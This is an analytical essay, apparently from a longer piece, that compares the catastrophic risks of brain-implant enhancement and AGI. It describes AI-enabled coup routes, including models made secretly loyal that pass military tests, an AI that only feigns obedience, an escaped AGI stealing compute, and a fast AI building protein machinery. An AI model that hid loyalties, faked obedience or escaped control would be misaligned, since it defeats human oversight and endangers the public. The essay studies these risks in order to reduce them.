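People already misuse AI, whereas nobody is known to have used a BCI to control a population. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers combine software that security teams wrote to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Attackers reportedly used one such tool to compromise the European Commission in October.

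As of 22 September, software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

The agents search more thoroughly than human attackers, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit, and said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

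AI also lets less skilled people do more damage. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise the AI's work into a larger operation, not in their technical skill.

All of this is crime and espionage, far below the level of a catastrophe. But it shows that hostile people start using new AI capabilities quickly and can often get them without the developer's consent. It is still uncertain how much power someone could gain by misusing an AGI.

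### How a few people could seize power with an obedient AGI

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research group concerned with the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI able to do all these jobs would remove that limit. It also argues that leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to exploit this, and that they could do so even in an established democracy.

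The most direct way to seize power with AI is to replace people with systems that obey one person. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. The designers might also tell the robots to obey the law, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. If the army deployed the robots in a crisis before anyone settled this, the president could order a coup that human soldiers would have refused to carry out.

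AI systems' loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace his human researchers with AI systems and instruct them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the next generation in the same way, and eventually some of their successors would run military equipment. The army would test the equipment before buying it, but the systems would be able to pass the tests. No other human would need to know about the secret loyalty.

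A third possibility is that a few people with sole access to the most capable systems could seize power even if the army used no AI. They could have the systems design weapons and build a private force in secret. They could also use the systems to plan a more conventional takeover through propaganda and legal loopholes. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI that matched human experts. The private force might not have to be large, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

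*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a slower route to control that nobody has to intend. A government might come to depend so heavily on one company's AI for intelligence and defence that it could no longer refuse the company anything.

After a successful coup, the new rulers could use machines to replace striking workers, and then the allies who had helped them take power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that no regime can be sure its human supporters will stay loyal for ever, but that the loyalty of AI supporters would be much easier to guarantee. AI could therefore give a regime the permanence that Rafferty expected from implants, without altering anyone's brain.

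These scenarios assume AI far beyond the systems of 2025, and most of the military ones also assume that armies will let machines fight without human control. Rival companies with equally good AI could expose or resist a plot, and developers can train their systems to refuse to help with one. Forethought believes that such measures, together with audits for hidden loyalties, could make the risk very low. But the executives and heads of state who might want to seize power are also the people best placed to weaken these measures.

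Better alignment would not necessarily help, because most alignment research tries to make an AI do what its developers intend, and someone planning a coup wants exactly that. If the AI only pretended to be obedient, the plotters might win and then lose power to the AI, which would be no better for everyone else. An AI that reliably refused certain orders, whoever gave them, would help. Augmented humans can also refuse, and may do so out of ordinary conscience, so a plotter who relied on them would still have to keep them loyal.

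### Access to skulls and access to computers

Someone who wants to control people through BCIs must implant a device in each of them. Rafferty counts a country as controlled once the government controls the implants of about a fifth of the population, which is ten million people in a country of 50 million. A thousand surgical teams, each operating on ten people a day for 300 days a year, would need more than three years to implant them all. Those still waiting for surgery would have strong reason to revolt, and many surgeons might refuse to take part.

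A government that can force millions of people to have brain surgery already has most of the power of a dictatorship, so compulsory implants would mainly help an existing tyranny last. An obedient AGI could help someone without an army take power and then keep it.

Someone who wants to misuse an AGI needs access to the computers that run it, or authority over the people who control them. A single theft or secret change to a model can affect every copy made from it. But this concentration also helps defenders, who can guard a few dozen large data centres and audit a few companies much more easily than they can protect millions of patients with brain implants. These protections are weaker if the owner of a data centre is the one planning a coup.

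The BCI dictatorship would probably need advanced AI as well. No police force could review the thoughts of ten million people without automation, and Rafferty assumes that machine-learning programs would scan the recordings. A regime with AI that capable could learn a great deal from phones, cameras and conversations without any surgery. Implants would still reveal the few people who never let their opinions show, which would be valuable to a ruler who depended on human soldiers and engineers. Once machines could do that work, the ruler would have little need for anyone's loyalty. One commenter on the 2020 post worried that such a ruler might then see no reason to keep the population alive.

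AGI looks like the greater danger for deliberate misuse, because it could both create a tyranny and preserve it, and because its abuser would not have to reach the victims one by one. The main exception is a world in which people get brain implants voluntarily. If millions bought them to keep up at work or to give their children an advantage, a later government would not have to operate on anyone and would need only the power to change the software. Much would then depend on whether the implants had been designed, years earlier, to write to the brain and accept new instructions remotely.

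## How fast each could act and whether it could be stopped

Once an augmented human or an AGI has become dangerous, a catastrophe depends on N, the chance that nobody stops it in time. Defenders have to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out before the damage becomes permanent. A mind that thinks much faster than the defenders leaves them less time, and one that can copy itself has to be stopped in many places. If the mind also improves quickly, defences that worked last month may fail this month. Early failures help defenders only if someone notices them, and a mistake that defenders can't undo may let the catastrophe happen.

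### Speed of thought

Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in a computer chip can switch billions of times. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that used this difference to think a million times faster than a person, fitting more than 19,000 years of thought into a week. In his scenario, the AI works out how to design proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and uses them to build microscopic machinery. This takes about a week, so people lose before they can decide to respond.

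Nobody has built an AI like that, and Yudkowsky presented the scenario as imaginary. The AI spends most of the week in the scenario waiting for laboratories and couriers, and its fast thinking would not speed them up. An AGI's speed would therefore matter most in work done entirely on computers, such as breaking into networks or persuading thousands of people at once. It would matter less where the AGI needed experiments or factories, which defenders could watch.

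As Bostrom argued, an augmented human would still think at about the speed of the brain, however fast their connection to a computer. They would also have to sleep, travel and win people over in conversation. The police and the courts work at the same speed, so they would at least have a chance to respond. But a slow threat isn't always easy to stop. The people who could have stopped Hitler did not, even though he took more than a decade to gain power, largely in public.

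### Copies, skulls and lifetimes

A developer can copy a trained AI model like any other large file, and the copy starts with everything the original has learned. The main limit on the number of copies is the supply of computers to run them. An AGI that escaped from its developer would have to rent or steal computing power, or trick someone into providing it. The owners of large data centres could deny it most of the computing power it needed if they knew what was running on their machines.

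An augmented human can't be copied, and each new one needs an operation. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. According to the paper, current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which would make millions of connections unsafe. Surgeons might add living brain tissue instead, but it would have to fit inside the skull, a limit that doesn't apply to a brain simulated on a computer.

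A newly augmented person would also need time to learn. Yudkowsky pointed out that even geniuses take years to master their field, and that the faster someone has to learn, the harder the augmentation is to achieve. Genetic enhancement would take longer still, because the children would have to grow up first.

Augmented people would also have only one body each, so a tyrant with an implant could be arrested or killed, and would eventually die of old age. An AGI with backups need not age, and destroying one copy would leave the others running.

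### The bird and the 747

Yudkowsky expected AI to come before brain enhancement because he thought biology would be so awkward to work with. He wrote that building a 747 from scratch is hard, but easier than enlarging a living bird in stages until it is the size of a 747 and still flies. The bird has to survive every stage, and it did not evolve to be enlarged, just as the brain did not evolve to be upgraded. An engineer who starts from scratch can choose parts that suit the job.

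He also argued that scanning a brain neuron by neuron and making it cleverer would take more computing power than the brain itself has, and a detailed understanding of how the brain works. Those resources would probably be more than enough to build an AI, so he expected somebody to build one before anyone had safely upgraded a person. He feared, too, that regulators would refuse to approve the necessary experiments on people.

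So far his forecast looks right. Eighteen years later, AI is much closer to AGI than implants are to strong enhancement. Neither exists yet, so the forecast could still be wrong, but AI progress would have to stall for a very long time.

His reasoning has held up less well. He thought engineers could not build intelligence without understanding it, just as nobody could build a flying machine without understanding flight. Developers have since produced very capable AI by training large networks that they only partly understand, so they built it without the knowledge that he hoped would also make it safe. His point about computing power does not apply to implants, but the difficulty of modifying a living brain does. For example, neurons die around implanted electrodes.

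The 747 argument is mainly about B, the chance of reaching dangerous capability. It gives a reason to expect AGI sooner, but the technology that arrives first is not necessarily harder to stop.

### How quickly each is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

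METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026, which is roughly a tenfold increase every year. Brain implants have improved much more slowly.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Doubling time |
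|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in one penetrating implant | about 100 (2004, BrainGate) | 1,024 (2026, Neuralink) | about 6.5 years |
| People with a Neuralink implant | 1 (January 2024) | more than 30 (November 2026) | about 7 months |
| Longest AI time horizon | about 1 hour (March 2025) | up to 27 hours (November 2026) | about 3.6 months |

The two time horizons come from different sets of tasks, so METR's doubling time can't be calculated exactly from them. The number of patients has grown quickly because it started at one. At the rate in the table, a penetrating implant would reach a million electrodes in about 65 years. Growth could be faster. Precision Neuroscience already places about 4,000 electrodes on the surface of the brain, and Merge Labs is aiming for hundreds of millions of connections.

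Estimates of AI progress are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work may differ even more from the tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI observed and 41 times the one Google observed. Naam also found that the gap was widening. AI seems to be weakest where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that when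 models had to design new AI evaluations in one METR test, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to software tasks with checkable answers, and the judgement needed to seize power may be improving more slowly. But even if AI's general ability took five times as long to double, it would double every 18 months, still over four times as fast as electrode counts do.

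AI helps build its own successors, whereas today's implants do not make anyone better at designing implants. METR studied this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

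The supply of computers could still slow this process. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, so a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers might have to wait for machines. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strictest versions of this view, but that a shortage of computers could begin to matter later. The shortage would then limit AI somewhat as the skull limits the brain, except that companies could ease it by buying more computers.

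### How long enhanced people could keep up

Given this difference in pace, Shulman estimated in a 2023 comment that the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months. He also doubted that an implant could greatly enhance an adult, since much of the variation in people's abilities arises during early brain development.

METR's figures make Shulman's estimate plausible. If an implant doubled the length of the tasks someone could manage, and AI was level with that person before the operation, AI would catch up in 3.6 months at its present rate of progress. If the implant increased that length tenfold, AI would catch up in about a year. These figures are only illustrative, because time horizons are a crude measure of intelligence. They also leave out Shulman's assumption that AI would speed up as it took over AI research.

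*We have to Upgrade*, the post he was replying to, was more hopeful about the technology. It gave rough guesses of about 15 years until people could upgrade themselves and about six until they lost control of AI, and proposed speeding up work on BCIs to close the gap. One commenter put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero, arguing that even if researchers already had a device that reliably made chimpanzees much cleverer, adapting it for humans, passing ethical reviews and running trials would probably take that long. Another commenter had begun a doctorate in neuroscience to enhance human intelligence, but left after concluding that it was more like 50 to 75 years away.

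The same delays would make a dangerous augmented human easier to anticipate. If the first strong enhancement takes decades of public research, governments will have decades, which they may waste, to decide who may have it and how to respond if something goes wrong. They may not have that time to prepare for AGI.

### Seeing early failures

In the 34 months between Neuralink's first implant and its permission for a pivotal trial, doctors could observe a few dozen patients, and the regulator could have refused to let the company continue. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can complete would double nine times in the same period. If a strong enhancement often drove people mad, the first cases would probably appear while very few people had it. Slow value drift or a malevolent user who behaved well throughout the trial would be harder to catch.

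AI systems fail more often and leave written records, so their developers have received many more warnings, but acting on them in time is difficult. A company may spend months understanding a fault in one model and by then be using a more capable one, in which the fault has disappeared or changed form. The title of a paper by Kinniment and colleagues says that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

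People outside the company see less. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic and still could not publish most of its best evidence. As a partial remedy, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law requiring AI companies to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. These evaluators could warn a government even if they could not tell the public everything they had seen.

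### Switching it off

A developer that controls every copy of an AI model can shut the model down, delete it or restore an earlier version exactly as it was, all without the model's consent. The developer loses this control if someone steals or publishes the model, because nobody can recall copies from computers they cannot find. Restoring an earlier version also does not undo harm that the newer one has already caused.

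Someone could switch off an implant too. If the user had relied on the device for much of their thinking, they would lose the extra ability at once, and ordinary police might then be able to deal with them. An implant with hundreds of millions of connections would probably also need an external power supply and a cooling system, which would be easy to disconnect.

But the brain would keep what it had learned. Someone who had used the implant to design a weapon might remember the design or have given it to friends. Years of thinking with the device might also have changed what the person cared about, and there would be no earlier version of the brain to restore. With deep brain stimulation, one patient's aggression rose and fell with the current, whereas the loss of verbal fluency persists with the device off. These effects are only limited evidence of what would happen after someone had reasoned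 with a machine for years.

The law would also give an augmented human protections that an AI lacks. In a democracy, officials who disabled an implant by force would be interfering with a person's body and mind, and a court would want evidence of a crime. Someone who had planned a catastrophe but not yet broken the law would be hard to stop. Laws that protect brain activity from companies, like Chile's constitutional amendment, might also prevent the state from inspecting it. And the person would probably have friends, colleagues and lawyers who believed in their innocence.

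An AI lacks the legal rights of an enhanced person, but its owner has them. A company may resist shutting down a system that earns much of its income, and so may customers who rely on it. Switching off a system that a government or army depends on could itself be dangerous. These are serious obstacles, but a company could delete its own model without having to prove in court that the model had done anything wrong.

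### Is biology a brake?

Surgery, slow learning, brain speed and death all limit how quickly an augmented human could become dangerous and how far one could go. Some people therefore consider enhancement safer than AGI. Their argument is good when the brain still does most of the thinking, but it weakens as more of the thinking moves to outside computers. A hybrid that does nearly all of its thinking on those computers is in effect an AGI.

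A thousand people whose implants connect them to a large external system would each need an operation, so their number would grow slowly. Engineers could then improve the external system for all of them overnight, without more surgery and without any limit from the size of a skull. The system could start with knowledge that would take a person years to acquire, and it could survive its user's death and pass to someone else. The living brain would still slow down any thought that had to pass through it, but competition would therefore push users to send fewer thoughts that way, weakening this limit on speed.

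Regulation can also slow enhancement, depending on where the surgery takes place. A company that wants to sell implants in the United States needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration, but a government that feared losing a race might skip the trials and operate on volunteers in secret. It would still need the years of learning.

### What a voluntary delay achieves

AGI has no biological limits to slow it down, so people would have to do so. Anthropic recently made a small attempt by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It did this mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called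 the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, including most of the work that leads to more capable models.

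Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model during this period for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. Researchers would lose little by waiting because they could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two".

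These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent, and nobody can check them against a world in which Anthropic did not wait. They also measure only the delay in capabilities. In six more weeks, security work could prevent a theft and alignment work could lower U, even if dangerous capabilities arrived hardly any later. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks refining recently trained models anyway.

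Competition makes a longer delay difficult. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained the reasoning with invented figures. If a company believes the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it builds powerful AI quickly but only 60% if a rival does, it has a reason not to stop alone. Several companies can believe this about one another at the same time.

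Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's policy to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

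Amodei wants the government to have the power to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. American regulators already have similar power over brain implants, and they gained it long before anyone had built a dangerous one. If AI becomes dangerously capable before governments have such power over it and are willing to use it, stopping it will depend on companies that each have strong reasons to continue.

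## How each technology changes the risk from the other

Augmented humans might work out how to align an AGI, or persuade governments to hold one back. They might also build an unfriendly AGI years before anyone else could. An AGI might invent powerful implants that nobody can design today. Each risk therefore depends on whether the other technology exists.

Small changes in these probabilities can decide whether enhancement raises or lowers the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that without enhancement AGI has a B of 80%, a U of 50% and an N of 20%, so the risk is 8%. Enhanced researchers would probably build it sooner, which might raise B to 90%, but they might also align it better and reduce U to 40%. The risk would then fall to 7.2%. But if they also outpaced regulators and N rose to 25%, the risk would be 9%.

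### Why enhancement might make AGI safer

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives the case for human intelligence amplification (HIA). His shortest argument is a version of Bostrom's reversal test for bias towards the status quo. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AGI, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest. More intelligence would therefore probably reduce the danger.

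Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't a proof, and both steps are open to doubt. Less intelligent people would take longer to build an AGI and might never manage it, so they might be safer. The present level of intelligence could also be the safest for a while, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are and a sudden change could disrupt them. He raises the second objection himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he argues the opposite case.

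His better argument is that good outcomes usually take more ideas than bad ones. Surgery, for example, takes much more knowledge than just cutting someone open, and an AGI that benefits humanity is much harder to build than one that does great harm. If an unaligned AGI would kill everyone, its builders must also understand alignment well enough in advance to get it right the first time, while someone who only wants a powerful AGI can learn from failed attempts. Extra brainpower should therefore help people align AGI more than it helps them build it recklessly.

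This contrast holds for faults that first appear in an AI system strong enough to win a conflict with humans. It is weaker for faults that show up earlier, because developers have learned a good deal about alignment from the failures of weak systems.

Advocates of brain implants for AI safety researchers place their hopes in a few exceptional people, because the best researchers and politicians achieve far more than good ones. A mathematician well beyond anyone alive might find a precise description of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An equally able negotiator might secure an international pause in AI development, but someone that persuasive could also raise the money for a reckless AGI project.

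How much enhancement would reduce the risk from AGI depends on how hard alignment is. Perhaps only a team with IQs above 200 could build a safe AGI, while people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build an unsafe one by trial and error. In that case, enhancement would have to come first. But if people in the lower range could solve alignment in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them, having more time would matter more than having smarter researchers.

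*HIA and X-risk part 1* also argues that enhancement would weaken the motives for building AGI. People want AGI partly because it might cure diseases and make energy cheap. Millions of geniuses could do much of that work, so there would be less reason to risk building AGI. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that some gifted children turn to AI because they grew up bullied or without equals, and want a project that needs nobody's permission. He has no idea how common this is, and says it could be 4% or 40% of cases.

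Companies and governments also want AGI to beat their rivals, and abundance would not remove that motive. Widespread enhancement would speed up science and economic growth in general, including the work that leads to AGI. Someone who thinks slower growth gives the world a better chance of solving alignment in time could therefore consider this acceleration bad, and the most important effect of enhancement.

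Cleverer AI developers might at least see the danger. Benson-Tilsen thinks sufficiently intelligent developers would recognise an unsafe AGI, just as someone who understands exponential growth fears a new disease at the first thousand cases. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss outside critics as people who don't understand the technology if those critics were plainly cleverer and better informed than they were. He concedes that very intelligent people can still deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete.

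### Why it might bring a dangerous AGI sooner

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen divides AI research into "Red" and "Blue", with many cases in between. Red research uses methods that already work in enormous training runs, while Blue is basic research into new methods. He thinks a Red project is the most likely to set off runaway improvement in AI at any given moment, but that Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

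Governments can regulate Red research more easily than Blue research because Red research needs large data centres, whose chips, electricity use and heat can be detected. Blue researchers can work with ordinary computers and conversation, so an inspector would struggle to find forbidden research or even define it.

Enhancement would most help work held up by a lack of difficult ideas, as Blue research typically is. Red research depends more on money and machines, so it would gain less directly. However, its salaries and prestige would attract many of the augmented people, and its leaders might hurry to finish an AGI before augmented people could overtake or stop them.

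Enhancement might help regulation least. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger of AGI, but explaining it to millions of people takes a lot of work. Politicians need time to absorb the warning and negotiate with one another, and lobbyists with a financial interest will oppose them. Benson-Tilsen expects that most people now alive would not be enhanced much, so they would not do any of this faster. This assumption is reasonable for genetic methods, which he thinks are the most feasible, but an implant could in principle enhance a legislator already in office.

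Even a modest difference in pace between researchers and regulators could matter a great deal if there is a threshold past which a dangerous project becomes too hard to find or stop. Researchers might gradually gain on regulators for years with little visible effect before reaching it. Benson-Tilsen compares this to tax evasion and the pirating of films and music.

Alignment also needs difficult ideas, but he gives reasons why it might gain less than other AI research. Developers who want a more capable system can see what the current one fails to do and try many remedies at once. A new training method often works with many different models, so one success leads to others. Alignment researchers more often make progress by discovering why a whole class of solutions can't work. They have to learn most of these reasons before they can choose a promising direction, so adding people leads to more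 duplicated effort. Alignment also depends on patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests don't measure.

If this is right, a large number of fairly clever people would mostly speed up AI, and alignment would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary ones. That favours giving a powerful implant to a small group of safety researchers over selling a mild one to millions. It would be very hard to keep the powerful implant secret or limit it to that group. Danger might limit its use, since only the most devoted would accept a treatment with, say, a 10% chance of causing cancer, and major brain surgery could have a similar effect. But a dangerous treatment might also appeal to reckless people, or to a government willing to operate on its own scientists.

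To reduce the risk from AGI, enhancement has to speed up alignment research more than the rest of AI research, or help people slow down the rest. If alignment research is already on course to finish too late, doubling the speed of both would only make AGI arrive sooner, with alignment still unsolved.

AI research from 2026 weakens parts of the argument on both sides. AI agents have found training methods that reduce known faults such as deception, so experiments on current systems can make progress on alignment. Recent mathematical proofs by AI also suggest that difficult ideas don't have to come from people. If AI supplies more of these ideas, augmented humans would do less to speed up either Blue research or alignment.

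Research on implants could affect AI even if nobody is ever augmented. Engineers trying to build simulated brain tissue may learn things about neurons that AI developers could use. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists neuroscience among the fields whose advances are more likely to help someone build a mind of any kind than a safe one.

### Would cleverer people have better judgement?

Much of the hope for enhancement depends on cleverer people also being wiser about AGI. They might be, up to a point, since psychologists have found that more intelligent people more often avoid some common errors of reasoning, though far from all of them. It is much less clear that judgement keeps improving above an IQ of about 140. Some very intelligent people would be content with an AI whose only aim was to maximise a mathematical measure of complexity, even though such an AI would have no reason to keep anyone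 alive.

If normal clever people fail to solve alignment in time, it may be because they lack rationality and philosophical skill, in which case raising their IQ might not help.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* sees evidence of this in how people behave now. By the commenter's revised estimate, several million people have an IQ above 145, but hardly any of them work on the danger from AI, even though it is now widely discussed. The commenter infers that intelligence does little to improve "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly.

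That inference may be hasty. Many of these people have careers and families, and few employers would pay them to work on AI risk. Others have considered the arguments and disagree. But this would also be true of many augmented people. Someone who replied to the comment guessed that enhancement would still be valuable, and that it would also be worth finding ways to improve other traits, for example through good parenting.

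*HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that wisdom and judgement are difficult mental tasks, so extra brainpower should improve them too. This is plausible, but it is hard to improve what can't be measured. IQ is fairly easy to measure, and there is no comparable test of wisdom. An implant developer could show that its customers had become better at puzzles long before anyone knew whether they were better at deciding what to do.

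Enhancement might also improve judgement about AI by making AI development depend more on designers' understanding and less on raw computing power. Developers who understood their systems would be better able to make them safe. The effect would probably be small, because developers can already train very capable systems without understanding them well.

### A few malevolent people

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued more generally in 2008 that cleverer people would speed up science, and that faster science would give small groups or single individuals the means to kill millions. A few people among billions will be malevolent enough to use those means. Moral bioenhancement, their term for drugs or genetic changes that would make people more moral, is a long way off. They conclude that faster scientific progress is in one respect for the worse until such methods exist.

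Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, include AI among the technologies that could give many people this power. Their argument rests on the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but most drivers never get a chance to save as many. A person's life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them ends it. Someone who made worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever would cause what they call Ultimate Harm. No one could do as much good, because no single act can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

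Benson-Tilsen starts from almost the same claim as Persson and Savulescu, but they infer that intelligence is dangerous because bad outcomes are easy, while he infers that people need more of it because good outcomes are difficult. The disagreement depends largely on whether those who would cause a disaster are already able to. If they are, more intelligence adds little danger and may greatly improve defence. If they still lack the ability, enhancement could supply it. Nuclear weapons have existed for decades, but nobody has yet built an AGI, so for now the ability still seems to be lacking in the case of AGI.

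In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist Harris (2010) calls the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them "manifestly absurd". His example is Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 helped overpower a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people. Harris also cites vaccination, which eradicated smallpox. Persson and Savulescu seem right to reply that a rescuer can save hundreds of lives only when something already threatens them, which is rare and outside the rescuer's control. The campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster.

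Harris is more persuasive when he argues that malevolence isn't the only danger. The astronomer Martin Rees warned that a globally connected world will have its fools, and that even one could be too many. Greater intelligence might prevent honest mistakes, which moral enhancement would not. This matters for AGI because most of the people trying to build it don't want a catastrophe. But making a mistake that large takes considerable ability. If the main danger comes from well-meaning people who are just clever enough to build something they can't control, enhancement could increase their number.

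Harris also objects that while people wait for moral enhancement, others will die of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured, and humanity will remain exposed to pandemics and asteroids. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that moral enhancement itself needs a great deal of new science, so slowing science would delay the proposed remedy. Gordon and Ragonese raise the same problem in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*.

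Fenton also criticises Persson and Savulescu's comparison, in the 2008 paper, of faster science to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little. They assumed that life is already so good that science can improve it only slightly, but it could do much more for someone whose crops have failed or who has an incurable disease. Forgoing faster science is also risky, since humanity might need cleverer scientists to survive a threat such as climate change. If AGI will arrive whether or not anyone becomes augmented, humanity might need them to survive AGI too.

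Persson and Savulescu answer that they never asked anyone to halt enhancement. They want research into both cognitive and moral enhancement, and accept that smarter scientists may be needed to develop moral enhancement in time. They don't expect intelligence to be enough, because good behaviour depends on wanting to do what one knows is right. On this view, an augmented AI developer could understand the danger and still take the risk for money or fame.

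Some historical evidence supports the optimists. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, by the journalist Ronald Bailey, notes that measured IQ in the United States rose by about 22 points between 1932 and 2002, while wars between countries became rarer. The English murder rate fell from about 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6. These figures make it unlikely that higher intelligence generally makes people more violent, although many other things changed over the same centuries. But they are averages, and the argument is about rare individuals with ever more powerful weapons.

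Enhancement would also benefit people who had not received it. If everyone became 1% more intelligent, nobody would notice much in daily life, but the economy might grow by a few per cent and governments might make fewer mistakes. Pocket's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* quotes Bostrom's view that there is "a strong prima facie case" for pursuing such technologies vigorously because they could reduce many risks. It then questions whether enhancement would help against someone who wants to destroy humanity. Smarter defenders would help against an attack they could see coming, but much less if one person could build an unfriendly AGI in secret and release it before anyone knew.

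### How AGI could change the risk from enhancement

All this assumes that augmented people will exist before AGI does, which now looks unlikely. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a genetically enhanced child born today would not be doing research for at least 20 to 25 years. The post argues that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk if AGI took 40 or 50 years to arrive. If AGI arrives much sooner, its effect on enhancement will matter more than the reverse.

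An AGI might greatly raise B for enhancement. It could design better electrodes, work out how neurons learn and write the software for simulated brain tissue. Enhancement would still take time, because surgeons would have to operate on people and watch for slow changes in their character. But people who felt useless beside an AGI might accept implants that nobody had tested for long.

The effect on the risk from enhancement depends on the kind of AGI. An aligned AGI could help doctors predict which implants would derange their users. It could also watch for dangerous augmented people, who would find it far harder to outwit than the police, so both U and N for enhancement might fall. An unfriendly AGI might cause a catastrophe before anyone had used the implants it designed, in which case enhancement could not cause one later. An AGI that obeyed its owners would make enhancement riskier than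 an aligned one would, since the owners could keep the best implants for themselves or use other implants to control the population.

### Counting a shared catastrophe once

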